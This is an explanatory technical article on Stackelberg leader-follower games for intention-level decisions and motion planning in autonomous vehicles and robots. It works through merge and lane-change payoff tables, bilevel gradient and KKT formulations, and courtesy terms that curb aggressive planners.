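# Stackelberg games for intention-level decisions in autonomous driving and robotics

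## Intentions, motion and the leader-follower game

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to an action first, taking into account how the other player, the follower, will respond after seeing it. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the idea in 1934, in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (*Market Structure and Equilibrium*), to describe a market in which one firm sets its output before its rival does. Engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars and mobile robots, which share roads and corridors with people who react to the machines' actions.

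Suppose two firms sell the same good, and each earns 4,000 minus their combined output on every unit it sells. If they choose their output at the same time, each makes about 1,333 units and earns about 1.78 million. If one firm commits first, it makes 2,000 units and earns 2 million, while its rival's best reply is to make 1,000 units and earn 1 million. The leader gains only because it cannot change its choice. Once the rival has settled on 1,000 units, the leader would earn more by cutting its own output to 1,500. The model therefore needs a follower who sees the leader's move and a leader who cannot undo it. A factory meets both conditions fairly easily, but a car in moving traffic may not.

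### One merge, two decisions

When a car on a motorway ramp has to join a lane in which another car is approaching, its software must choose a strategic intention and plan the car's motion. A strategic intention is a discrete choice about the interaction, in this case whether to merge now, ahead of the other car, or wait and merge behind it. Motion planning computes the positions, speeds and steering over the next few seconds that carry out the intention.

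There are only a few intentions to choose from, and their value depends mostly on the other driver, while there are infinitely many trajectories, which depend on the car's own dynamics, comfort and the shape of the road. Trajectory planners also tend to look about one second ahead, whereas a merge takes several. A trajectory planner that improves its plan in small steps can miss the better intention. If it starts from a path that merges behind the car already in the lane, every gradual change towards a path ahead of that car leads through paths that hit it.

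### Predicting first and planning afterwards

Most driving software ignores how other drivers will respond to its choices of intention and motion. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual design as a pipeline in which one module predicts where the surrounding cars will go, and a planner then treats those cars as moving obstacles with fixed paths.

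Suppose the cars in the target lane are 20 metres apart and the merging car needs a 30-metre gap to enter safely. A predictor that extrapolates present speeds forecasts 20-metre gaps throughout its prediction horizon. The merging car has no safe gap under this forecast, so it waits at the end of the ramp, although the driver behind the gap might well have slowed down to let it in. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

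Better prediction does not cure it. The obvious suspect is vagueness: without fresh measurements, a standard tracking filter grows less certain of a pedestrian's position with every step it predicts, until the possible positions cover the whole floor. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, therefore considered a planner that knows exactly where everyone will walk. Write $f^R$ for the robot's path and $z^1, \dots, z^n$ for the paths of $n$ people. The planner minimises

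$$c(f^R, z^1, \dots, z^n)$$

over $f^R$ alone, because the people's paths are constants in that expression. Each extra person takes up more of a fixed floor, so the cheapest path left to the robot gets more expensive, and in a dense enough crowd no acceptable path remains. People walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to send such a robot on a long detour, even if they would have made room for it. In one trial in a dining hall at Caltech the robot ran into a wall while trying to get out of people's way. Over 488 runs in that hall, a planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as Trautman's best planner, which predicted the people and the robot jointly.

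A planner that treats people as moving obstacles ignores how the machine's own movement affects them, both in a lunchtime crowd and, less severely, in a single merge. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) showed this for driving. In its merging example, the automated car went in behind the human driver when its planner treated that driver as a moving obstacle, and ahead when the planner predicted that the driver would brake.

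Adding the missing term carelessly creates another hazard. Trautman also considered a model in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot picks, but rejected it because it assumes the robot fully controls the crowd, which would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. Game theory avoids that assumption by giving the other driver their own payoffs, so the driver responds to what the car does but yields only when that gives them a higher payoff.

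### The merge as a game

In this game, the merging car can either merge or wait, and the lane car can either yield or hold its speed. Each cell below lists the merging car's payoff first and the lane car's second.

| | Lane car yields | Lane car holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging car merges** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Merging car waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The numbers are illustrative. Going first is worth 3 and going second is worth 1. If both hang back, they lose time for nothing and get 0, and if both press on they crash, or nearly do, at a cost of 10 each. A working controller computes such values from a formula. Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, gave each vehicle a cost, which is a payoff with the sign reversed:

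$$J_i = \theta_1 J_{\text{speed}} + \theta_2 J_{\text{effort}} + \theta_3 J_{\text{collision}}$$

The speed term grows as the car departs from its desired speed, and the effort term grows with the square of its acceleration. The collision term rises smoothly as the predicted gap between the vehicles falls below a safe distance. The weights $\theta$ set how much each term counts, so different weights define a different game.

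A player's best response is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given the other player's action. If the merging car merges, the lane car gets 1 by yielding and −10 by holding its speed, so its best response is to yield. If the merging car waits, the lane car's best response is to hold its speed, which gives it 3 instead of 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. With $U_1$ for the merging car's payoff and $U_2$ for the lane car's, the pair $(a^*, b^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

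$$U_1(a^*, b^*) \ge U_1(a, b^*) \quad \text{and} \quad U_2(a^*, b^*) \ge U_2(a^*, b)$$

for every alternative $a$ and $b$. The merge game has two such pairs in which neither car randomises. In merge/yield, the merging car would drop from 3 to 0 by waiting, and the lane car from 1 to −10 by holding its speed. In wait/hold speed, the merging car would drop from 1 to −10 by merging, and the lane car from 3 to 0 by yielding. The other two cells fail the test. After a crash either car would rather have given way, and when both hang back either would rather have gone.

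The two pure-strategy Nash equilibria avoid both the crash and the stand-off, but the Nash condition does not determine which car goes first. In a third equilibrium, both cars randomise. Each takes its bolder action with probability 3/14, so both hang back in about 62% of encounters and they collide in nearly 5%. Each car's expected payoff is about 0.21, well below the 1 it would get by going second.

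Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs Leader. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* (Merrick and Shafi, 2013) gives the examples of two drivers merging from two lanes into one and two drivers at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Leader differs from the better-known game of Chicken in how it ranks mutual caution. In Chicken, a player does better when both swerve than when swerving alone, whereas a merging driver does worse when both wait than when giving way alone. Both merging drivers would therefore rather go second than have a stand-off, and they disagree only about who should go second.

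Not every merge has this structure. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) illustrates merging with a table in which one vehicle gets a higher payoff from yielding than from accelerating, whatever the other vehicle does. Yielding is then a dominant strategy, so the vehicle does not need to model the other driver. Lin and Tian add that dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic.

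### Letting one car commit first

Now let one car lead. Write $U_L$ and $U_F$ for the leader's and the follower's payoffs, and $BR(a)$ for the follower's best response to the leader's action $a$. The leader chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \; U_L\big(a, BR(a)\big), \qquad BR(a) = \arg\max_{b} \; U_F(a, b).$$

The pair $(a^*, BR(a^*))$ is the Stackelberg equilibrium. Finding it is a bilevel optimisation problem because the leader's problem contains the follower's.

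If the merging car leads, it merges, because the lane car then yields and the merging car gets 3. Waiting would get it only 1, because the lane car would hold its speed. If the lane car leads, it holds its speed, because the merging car's best response is to wait (1 is better than −10) and the lane car gets 3. Yielding would get the lane car only 1, because the merging car would merge. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the order of play alone determines who goes first. This holds only if the two cars agree on the order, since they end up in the −10 cell if both play leader.

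Kataria and colleagues saw the same contrast in simulation, with two vehicles approaching an intersection from a standstill. Under a Nash controller both vehicles yielded, which avoided a collision but left the right of way unresolved. With one vehicle as leader and the other as follower, the leader crossed and the follower yielded. But when the follower started with a speed advantage, the leader would still yield if the predicted collision cost grew large enough. In the small merge game the leader always goes first, but only because the game's payoffs ignore the cars' positions and speeds.

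When each player has only a few actions, a computer can solve the game by brute force. It tries every follower action against each leader action to find the follower's best response, then chooses the leader action with the best result for the leader. Kataria and colleagues did this over a short list of candidate accelerations, and 95% of decisions took less than 6.6 microseconds on a laptop. If the players choose whole trajectories, finding the follower's best response becomes a continuous optimisation problem that the planner has to solve for every candidate plan, which makes the computation much harder.

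The definition doesn't specify which reply the follower chooses when two are equally good. A strong (optimistic) Stackelberg equilibrium breaks the tie in the leader's favour, and a weak (pessimistic) one breaks it against the leader. Suppose, implausibly, that the lane driver disliked yielding as much as crashing, so that merge/yield also gave the lane car a payoff of −10. Merging would still be worth 3 to the merging car under the strong rule, so it would go, but −10 under the weak rule, so it would wait.

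Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that in almost all finite games, if the leader's best commitment is a single definite action, the follower has only one best reply, so the rule for breaking ties makes no difference. If the best commitment is a random mixture of actions, the follower almost always has another equally good reply that hurts the leader. This is a serious problem for security patrols, which randomise on purpose. In the merge game, neither leader has reason to randomise, because a definite action already earns 3, the highest payoff in the table. Near-ties are a more realistic worry on the road, because a driver who is almost indifferent may choose either action.

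### Followers who err and plans that unfold over time

A noisily rational follower picks better actions with higher probability but does not always pick the best one. Game theorists also call this a Boltzmann or quantal response. In the form that Fisac and colleagues used, the probability that the human takes action $a_H$ in state $s$, after the automated car takes action $a_A$, is

$$P(a_H \mid s, a_A) = \frac{e^{Q_H(s, a_A, a_H)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q_H(s, a_A, a')}},$$

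where $Q_H$ is the total payoff that the human can expect from that point on.

In the merge game, when the car merges, yielding is worth 11 more to the lane driver than holding speed, so under the formula the driver holds speed about once in 60,000 encounters. Dividing every payoff in the table by ten changes no best response or equilibrium, but the driver then holds speed about one time in four. At that rate, merging has an expected value of about −0.25 on the original scale and waiting about 0.57, so the leader should wait. The scale of the payoffs therefore determines how reliably the modeled driver picks the better action, and an engineer has to estimate it from how people drive.

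Real merges also last longer than one move, so a strategy has to specify what a player does at every step. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) defines the two main kinds of strategy by what the player knows when acting. With an open-loop strategy, the player uses only the initial state $x_0$ and fixes the whole sequence of actions at the start, so a merging car would decide its next five seconds of acceleration before it moves. With a feedback strategy, the player chooses each action from the current state $x_t$, so the car would use a rule that maps the current gap and speeds to an acceleration.

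An open-loop Stackelberg leader chooses its later actions partly for their effect on the follower's earlier ones. The car may plan to accelerate hard for three seconds because that plan makes the lane driver brake in the first. Once the driver has braked, the hard acceleration is no longer needed, so a planner that solves the problem again will choose something gentler. This is time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was optimal at the start is no longer optimal when the planner recomputes it later. The firm had the same incentive to cut its output once its rival had settled. Simaan and Cruz pointed out the problem in 1973, as *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) recounts. It arises even for a rule that responds to the state, if the leader fixes that rule at the start for the whole game.

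A feedback Stackelberg equilibrium avoids this problem because its solver works backwards from the last step. At each step the leader picks its best action, assuming both players will play their equilibrium strategies afterwards, so recomputing the solution later doesn't change it. The follower also needs less information. In Fisac and colleagues' version, the human driver responds at each step to the car's current action and doesn't need to know its future trajectory. However, the leader can no longer influence the follower now by committing to later behaviour.

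Most automated vehicles replan constantly using model predictive control (MPC), which Trautman calls receding horizon control. The planner optimises over a short horizon, the vehicle carries out the first part of the plan, and the planner replans from the new state. Kataria and colleagues' controller planned 1.5 seconds ahead and, on a one-tenth-scale car, replanned 100 times a second, so the car followed each plan for only a hundredth of a second. If a leader-follower model assumes that the other driver responds to the full 1.5-second plan, it has that driver responding to a plan the car may never carry out.

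Researchers disagree about who should lead. *HCOMC* (2025), a control framework for highway merging, makes the lane-changing car the leader because that car meets the traffic situation first. Fisac and colleagues object to planners that treat the human as a pure follower who never tries to influence the car. Others model the drivers as deciding at the same time, with no leader. Researchers also disagree about which level of planning the game should cover. It can determine the intention and leave the driving to a separate planner, cover whole trajectories, or look several seconds ahead in a simplified model that guides a detailed short-range one.

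## The view that the car should lead and anticipate the human's whole trajectory

In the planner that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2016, the car and the human driver play a single game over whole trajectories, with the car as leader. The planner has no separate step for choosing a strategic intention, so the car merges ahead or behind depending on which trajectory scores best. Many later designs split this game into layers, and the undivided version is the baseline for judging them.

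Sadigh and colleagues argue that since a car influences nearby drivers anyway, its planner should predict that influence and use it. In their simulations, a car that planned this way merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes so that a driver moved into a third, and reversed slightly at an intersection so that the other driver went first. The optimisation produced these moves without anyone programming them as signals.

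### From a full game to a best response

In the most general game between the car and the driver, each maximises their own reward without knowing the other's. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives three reasons for not solving this game. Solving it is computationally intractable. When the two rewards differ, the game has many equilibria, and the car cannot tell which one the driver has in mind. And people don't seem to make everyday decisions by solving games.

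Sadigh and colleagues therefore simplify the game. They estimate the driver's reward function from recorded driving and then treat it as known. They use MPC with a short horizon. They assume that the driver extrapolates the car's past motion and chooses the best response to that fixed extrapolation, which makes the problem a Stackelberg game. Finally, they set the driver's extrapolation equal to the car's computed plan, arguing that a person can predict a car's motion well enough over a short horizon. They accept that this model would fail against an adversary but expect it to work in ordinary traffic.

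An even simpler assumption is that the person and the robot want the same thing. The planner can then optimise both trajectories together, as if it controlled the person too. Dragan reports that this works surprisingly well if the robot keeps replanning. In an online experiment, 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot partner, and the teams finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed the joint plan after each of the person's moves than when it kept its first plan. But two drivers heading for different destinations don't share a reward, so Dragan prefers the best-response model for driving.

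### The nested problem and its gradient

Write $u_L$ for the car's steering and acceleration over the next $N$ steps, $u_F$ for the driver's, and $x_0$ for the current positions and speeds. The car solves

$$u_L^* = \arg\max_{u_L} \; U_L\big(x_0, u_L, u_F^*(u_L)\big), \qquad u_F^*(u_L) = \arg\max_{u_F} \; U_F(x_0, u_L, u_F).$$

This is the Stackelberg definition from the merge game, with whole trajectories in place of single moves. Each payoff is a sum of rewards over the $N$ steps. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features: how close the driver's car is to the road's edges, to the middle of its lane and to the other car, how far its speed is from the limit, and how well it is aligned with the road. Sadigh and colleagues recorded one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on preset routes, then found the weights that best explained that person's driving.

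The car cannot try every trajectory, so it starts from a candidate plan and improves it step by step, following the gradient of its payoff. A change in the plan affects the payoff directly and also through the driver's reply:

$$\frac{dU_L}{du_L} = \frac{\partial U_L}{\partial u_L} + \frac{\partial U_L}{\partial u_F}\,\frac{\partial u_F^*}{\partial u_L}.$$

A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle has only the first term. The second depends on the slope of the driver's reply, $\partial u_F^* / \partial u_L$, which has no ready formula because the reply is itself the result of an optimisation. Sadigh and colleagues get it by implicit differentiation. At the driver's best reply, no small change in $u_F$ improves the driver's payoff, so

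$$\frac{\partial U_F}{\partial u_F}\big(x_0, u_L, u_F^*(u_L)\big) = 0.$$

This first-order condition holds for every plan the car might choose, so its derivative with respect to $u_L$ must also be zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2 U_F}{\partial u_F^2}\,\frac{\partial u_F^*}{\partial u_L} + \frac{\partial^2 U_F}{\partial u_F \, \partial u_L} = 0.$$

Solving for the slope gives

$$\frac{\partial u_F^*}{\partial u_L} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 U_F}{\partial u_F^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 U_F}{\partial u_F \, \partial u_L}.$$

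The matrix in square brackets measures how quickly the driver's payoff falls as the driver departs from the best reply, and the other measures how much the car's plan shifts the driver's incentives. A driver who cares a lot about keeping a steady speed and little about the car therefore has a slope near zero, and the car gains almost nothing by trying to influence them.

For each candidate plan, the planner solves the driver's problem, computes the slope at the solution and assembles the gradient. It passes the gradient to L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses successive gradients to estimate the curvature of the payoff. The planner repeats this until the plan stops improving, and the car then carries out its first step.

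The formula requires a smooth reward, an invertible matrix in the brackets and a driver who isn't already at a limit such as full braking. It also gives only the change in the reply to a small change in the plan, so it can't predict a jump from one reply to another, such as when a driver stops holding speed and decides to yield. When researchers later ran this gradient underneath a long-horizon strategic layer, some simulated cars collided.

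### A worked example with one number each

Suppose the car and the driver each choose a single number, which stands for how hard they push into a shared stretch of road. Each would like to push with strength 2, but each also pays when the two numbers don't add up to 2. The costs are

$$J_L = (u_L - 2)^2 + (u_L + u_F - 2)^2, \qquad J_F = (u_F - 2)^2 + (u_F + u_L - 2)^2.$$

The driver's first-order condition is $2(u_F - 2) + 2(u_F + u_L - 2) = 0$, which gives the reply

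$$u_F^* = 2 - \frac{u_L}{2}.$$

The slope is −1/2, so the driver gives up half a unit for every unit the car adds. The general formula gives the same slope, since the second derivative of $J_F$ in $u_F$ is 4, the cross derivative is 2, and −2/4 = −1/2.

If the car and driver choose at the same time, the Nash equilibrium is 4/3 each, at a cost of 8/9 each. The direct term in the car's gradient is zero there, so a planner that takes the driver's action as fixed would stop. The second term is −2/3, because the car's cost rises by 4/3 for each unit the driver adds, and the driver reduces their action by 1/2 for each unit the car adds. The total derivative is therefore −2/3, so the car can lower its cost by pushing harder. Substituting the driver's reply into the car's cost gives $(u_L - 2)^2 + u_L^2/4$, which is smallest at $u_L = 1.6$. The driver replies with 1.2.

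| | Car's choice | Driver's choice | Car's cost | Driver's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Car leads | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Lowest total cost | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

By leading, the car cuts its own cost by 10% and raises the driver's by 44%. The last row shows the choices that minimise the sum of the two costs. The car's cost there is the same as when it leads, and the driver's is much lower, but neither would stay at 1.2 without a reason to care about the other. As leader, the car also has the same incentive to back down as the firm that committed first. Once the driver has settled on 1.2, the car could lower its cost by easing off to 1.4.

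Leading harms the follower here because the two agents' objectives conflict. Dragan describes a robot that leads for the person's benefit. The robot hands someone an object to put down at a goal location. People tend to grip the object in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm or change their grip to put it down. The robot predicts this short-sighted response and holds the object so that the most comfortable grip at the handover is also a good one at the goal. It solves the same kind of nested problem as the car, but it optimizes for the person's comfort.

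### What the 2016 experiments showed

Sadigh and colleagues first tested the planner in simulation, against a driver who behaved exactly as the model predicted, and then with people. Ten licensed drivers with at least two years' experience used a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the automated car's reward was similar to the one learned from the human driver, so it mainly avoided collisions and kept its speed up. In the experimental condition, the car was also rewarded when the human took a particular action.

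In the first scenario, the car earned extra reward for slowing the person down. It merged in front of them, and they drove significantly slower (F = 228.54, p < 0.0001) than in the control condition, where their speed kept rising. In the second, the car started ahead of the person in the same lane and earned extra reward when they moved to one side. It straddled two lanes, and people moved left or right as the reward specified (p < 0.0001 for left, p < 0.001 for right). In the third, at an intersection, significantly more people crossed first when the car earned extra reward for letting them.

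These results show that the car could shift people's driving in a chosen direction using a reward function learned from someone else. In the first scenario, people's speeds changed in the intended direction but differed from those of the simulated driver that followed the car's model. The study was also small, used a basic simulator and paired one automated car with one person at a time. Because the experimental car was rewarded for changing what people did, the study measured whether it could influence them, not whether a car pursuing its own journey would travel better or leave other drivers content.

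In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues later found that a car was more efficient when it planned for the driver's response to its actions than when it treated the driver as a moving obstacle. They modelled the driver as noisily rational. They also let the car learn about a driver by probing, for example by inching forward at an intersection to see how the driver reacted. A later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the approach as a two-player leader-follower game and emphasises steering people towards safer outcomes. Fisac and colleagues kept a similar nested optimiser, but only for the last stage of their planner, where it looks half a second ahead.

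### Turning the driver's problem into constraints

The 2016 planner penalizes collisions in the reward but does not forbid them, and its formula for the slope ignores limits on what the driver can do. In the one-number example, suppose the driver cannot go below 1.3, just as a real driver can brake only so hard. A car that ignores this limit still chooses 1.6 and predicts a reply of 1.2. The driver stops at 1.3, so the car's cost is 0.97 instead of 0.80, which is worse than the 0.89 it would have had without leading. A car that accounts for the limit chooses 1.4, the point where the driver reaches it, and has a cost of 0.85.

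Burger, Fischer and colleagues, in *Interaction-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles using Bi-level Optimization*, a 2022 paper from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, handle such limits by replacing the driver's optimisation problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. Let $z_L$ and $z_F$ stand for the states and controls of the car and the driver. The driver minimises $J_F$ subject to equations $h_F = 0$, which describe how the vehicle moves, and inequalities $g_F \le 0$, which cover its physical limits and the need to avoid collisions. The planner then solves one problem over both trajectories at once:

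$$\min_{z_L, z_F, \lambda, \mu} \; J_L(z_L, z_F)$$

subject to the car's own constraints and

$$\nabla_{z_F}\big[J_F + \lambda^\top h_F + \mu^\top g_F\big] = 0, \quad h_F = 0, \quad g_F \le 0, \quad \mu \ge 0, \quad \mu^\top g_F = 0.$$

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the condition "the derivative is zero" to problems with constraints. The multipliers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ measure how much the driver would gain if each constraint were loosened slightly. The last condition, called complementarity, means that a limit's multiplier can be nonzero only when the driver is at that limit. In the example with a limit of 1.3, the multiplier is zero whenever the car chooses 1.4 or less. When the car chooses 1.6, the multiplier is 0.4 because the driver would like to go below the limit and cannot.

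In the gradient method, the planner solves the driver's problem again for each candidate plan. In the KKT method, the solver adjusts the car's trajectory, the driver's trajectory and the multipliers together, and the driver's trajectory has to be a best response only at the end. If the driver's problem has no constraints, the KKT stationarity condition is the same first-order condition that Sadigh and colleagues differentiate.

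The complementarity condition makes this single problem hard for standard solvers. For every limit, either the multiplier or the slack must be zero, so the set of allowed solutions has sharp corners. Burger and colleagues relax the condition to $\mu^\top g_F \ge -\varepsilon$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the solution closer to a true best response, but the solver may fail if $\varepsilon$ is too small.

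The KKT conditions also guarantee a best response only when the driver's problem is convex, which means roughly that it has only one locally best solution. A driver who could pass another car on either side has at least two. Burger and colleagues therefore use linear approximations of the driver's constraints and a quadratic approximation of the driver's cost. The planned response is then the best only among trajectories close to the starting guess.

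Their planner looks 6 seconds ahead in 30 steps. It caps braking at 8 m/s² and acceleration at 3 m/s², and models each vehicle as two circles that must not overlap the other vehicle's circles. In their basic scenario, the car is 10 metres ahead of the driver in the next lane, both travel at 10 m/s, and the car's goal is to change lanes. When rewarded for slowing the driver to 7.5 m/s, the car moved in front and braked. When rewarded for pushing the driver into the next lane to the left, it braked hard and steered left.

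The most informative run had no such reward. Burger and colleagues raised the driver's desired speed to 15 m/s and had the car minimise only its own cost. The car changed lanes at once and kept its speed, and the driver had to brake hard and stay behind it. The car cut in because its planner predicted that the driver would brake. Its objective included no term for the driver, so that braking added nothing to the car's cost.

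The simulated driver in all these runs followed the model that the planner used, so the runs show what the optimiser does when its predictions are right. Burger and colleagues, like Sadigh and colleagues, justify letting the driver respond to the car's actual plan by arguing that people can predict a car over short horizons, but the planner's six-second horizon is a long time for a driver to foresee another car's steering and acceleration. The Karlsruhe group later timed an extended version of the planner, written in Python, at an average of 84 to 97 milliseconds per solution on a laptop processor, which is fast enough to replan about ten times a second.

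### Aggression and courtesy

The obvious objection to this approach is that it produces cars that bully people. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, argue that selfish objectives did little harm as long as planners stayed out of everyone's way, because the conservative prediction hid the selfishness. Once a planner knows that people will react, the same objective leads it to cut them off or to edge into intersections to go first. Their remedy is to change the objective. The car minimises

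$$J_L + \lambda_c \max\{0, \; J_F - J_F^{\text{alt}}\},$$

where $J_F$ is the driver's cost given the car's plan, $J_F^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative situation, and $\lambda_c$ sets how much the car cares. The courtesy term counts only the harm that the car adds. If the car simply paid for the driver's whole cost, it would also pay for troubles it hadn't caused, such as a slow lorry ahead, and might become too timid. The maximum with zero means that the car earns nothing for making the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory, according to which people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

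In the one-number example, the driver's cost would be zero if the car didn't push at all, so the courtesy term measures the driver's cost relative to zero. As leader, the car chooses $u_L = 4/(2.5 + \lambda_c)$. With no courtesy this is 1.6. With $\lambda_c = 0.5$ it is 4/3, the same as in simultaneous play, so this much courtesy cancels the advantage of leading. With $\lambda_c = 1$ the car's cost is 1.06 and the driver's is 0.65.

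The choice of alternative also matters. Sun and colleagues compared three in a scenario where a human driver wants to turn right while the automated car approaches from the left.

| Alternative used to measure harm | Driver's best move in that alternative | What the courteous car did |
|---|---|---|
| The car is not there | Turn at once | Slowed and let the driver go first |
| The car acts only to help the driver | Turn at once | Slowed and let the driver go first |
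| The car keeps doing what it was doing | Slow down | Went first |

Under the last alternative, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the car did no additional harm by going first. But a car that was already driving aggressively could continue to do so and still count as courteous, so this definition suits a car with the right of way better than one forcing its way in.

Sun and colleagues simulated roads at one-tenth scale, with a planning horizon of one second. When the car and the driver both started at 0.85 m/s, a selfish car merged ahead with a small gap and the driver braked. As $\lambda_c$ rose, the car left a larger gap, until the driver didn't need to brake at all. When both started at 0.9 m/s, the selfish car still cut in, but the courteous one slowed and merged behind, so raising this one weight could change the car's intention as well as its motion. In a left turn across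 oncoming traffic, the selfish car turned immediately and forced the driver to brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection.

In a scenario with an obstacle in the car's lane, the selfish car pulled into the oncoming lane to get past and made the human driver brake, while the courteous car waited. When Sun and colleagues added a third car behind the automated one and made the courtesy weight $\lambda_c$ large enough, the automated car backed up to block the third car until the human had passed. They say that this may not be practical on a real road, but it shows that giving one person's convenience a heavy weight can greatly inconvenience someone else.

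To find out whether people drive this way, Sun and colleagues took 153 left lane changes from NGSIM, a dataset of highway traffic filmed from nearby buildings. These were recorded on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They learned two cost functions from 100 of the lane changes, one with features for speed, comfort, safety and reaching the target lane, and another that added the courtesy term. On the other 53, the courteous version planned trajectories closer to the drivers' actual ones and left more room for the car behind. These held-out cases are better evidence than the training data, where an extra feature nearly always improves the fit. They don't prove that the drivers were being kind, because someone who leaves room for fear of a rear-end collision would produce similar trajectories.

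Sun and colleagues also formulate the problem with the car as leader, but in their experiment they solve it approximately, by alternately optimising each party's actions while holding the other's fixed. In the one-number example, this procedure settles at 4/3 each instead of reaching the leader's 1.6, because each step ignores how the other party would respond. Their simulations are therefore better evidence about the objective than about leadership. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how to set $\lambda_c$. Copying it from human drivers would make the car as courteous as people are, which may not be what its designers want, and it can be hard to be courteous to everyone when many people are around.

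Others have built the trade-off into the planner differently. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, weighted the other driver's reward by a "selfishness factor" and tested six settings on 21 people, who had to swap lanes with an automated car on a simulated two-lane highway. Both cars merged faster when the factor balanced the two rewards. Burger and colleagues minimised a shared cost, $\alpha J_F + (1 - \alpha) J_L$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the car accelerated during the lane change and exceeded its preferred speed, so the driver braked less. At $\alpha = 0.99$, it interfered so little that it behaved much like a planner that predicts first and plans afterwards. With the shared cost, a car in front also, oddly, keeps driving above its preferred speed for the benefit of the car behind, which few people do.

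Their alternative was a hard limit that let the car minimize its own cost as long as its plan never made the driver brake harder than 2 m/s². The car then accelerated while changing lanes, and the driver's braking stayed within the limit. Such a limit is easier to explain to a regulator or a passenger than a weight because it has a unit. But like the courtesy term, it restricts only the braking that the planner predicts. If the driver is looking at a phone, the planner may predict a comfortable 2 m/s² of braking while the driver doesn't brake until it is too late.

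Fisac and colleagues agree that a car's behaviour depends on its objective and that a game-theoretic car need not be aggressive, but they trace the aggression to the assumption that the human is a pure follower. The one-number example partly supports both views. The car pushes to 1.6 only because the driver gives way and never pushes back, but a modest courtesy weight undoes the effect without changing that assumption. The two remedies differ when the assumption is false, because a courteous car would still mispredict the driver's response and would therefore base its courtesy on the wrong prediction.

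Courtesy also does not determine which manoeuvre the car chooses. These solvers improve a plan in small steps, so the starting guess largely determines the intention. The Karlsruhe group concluded the same about its own planner and advised pairing it with a higher-level behaviour planner that proposes manoeuvres to try.

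## The view that a game should choose the manoeuvre and a separate planner should drive it

The simplest way to choose a manoeuvre before planning the motion is a leader-follower game over a few options, such as changing lanes or keeping the current one. A separate planner then works out the steering and speed. Lin and Tian describe a common pairing, in which the car uses a Stackelberg game to decide when to change lanes and model predictive control (MPC) to make the change.

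When the game only has to choose a manoeuvre, each side has a few options, so the computer can try every combination and cannot get stuck on the wrong side of another car as a gradient method can. An engineer can read the table of payoffs and see why the car chose to wait. Teams can also build and check the game and the planner separately, which *CoMoCAVs* (2025), a planning framework for connected cars, links to verifiable safety guarantees.

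### From a table of costs to a steering command

*An Integrated Framework of Decision Making and Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hang, Lv and colleagues, 2020) starts with a car stuck behind a slow bus. The car is the leader in the game and can change to the left lane or stay. A driver already in the left lane is the follower and can speed up or slow down. The table lists the car's cost first, then the driver's, and lower is better.

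| | Other driver speeds up | Other driver slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Car changes lane** | 1, 6 | 3, 4 |
| **Car stays** | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |

If the car changes lanes, the other driver's best response is to slow down, which gives that driver a cost of 4 instead of 6, and the car's cost is 3. If the car stays, the other driver speeds up, and the car's cost is 2. The car therefore stays behind the bus.

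Changing lanes gives the car a lower cost than staying, whether the other driver speeds up (1 instead of 2) or slows down (3 instead of 4). If both chose at once, the car would change lanes, the other driver would slow down, and the car's cost would be 3. As leader, the car can reduce its cost to 2 by staying, because the other driver then speeds up. Like the leaders in the earlier examples, it then has an incentive to go back on its choice. Changing lanes after all would cut its cost to 1 but double the other driver's from 3 to 6.

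In the full design, Hang and colleagues computed the car's cost as a weighted sum, much as Kataria and colleagues did at an intersection:

$$J_L = w_s J_{\text{safety}} + w_c J_{\text{comfort}} + w_p J_{\text{progress}}.$$

The safety term depends on the gap to the vehicle ahead if the car stays in its lane, or to the vehicle it would move in front of if it changes lanes. The term contains one over the squared gap, so it rises steeply as the gap closes. The comfort and progress terms work like Kataria and colleagues' effort and speed terms. The other driver's cost has the same form.

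Such formulas are easy to get wrong. The safety term also includes closing speed, but the published formula puts the squared speed difference in the denominator, so the penalty falls as closing speed rises. A second design from the same year, in *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Hang, Lv and colleagues, 2020), multiplies by the squared difference instead, so a faster approach increases the penalty.

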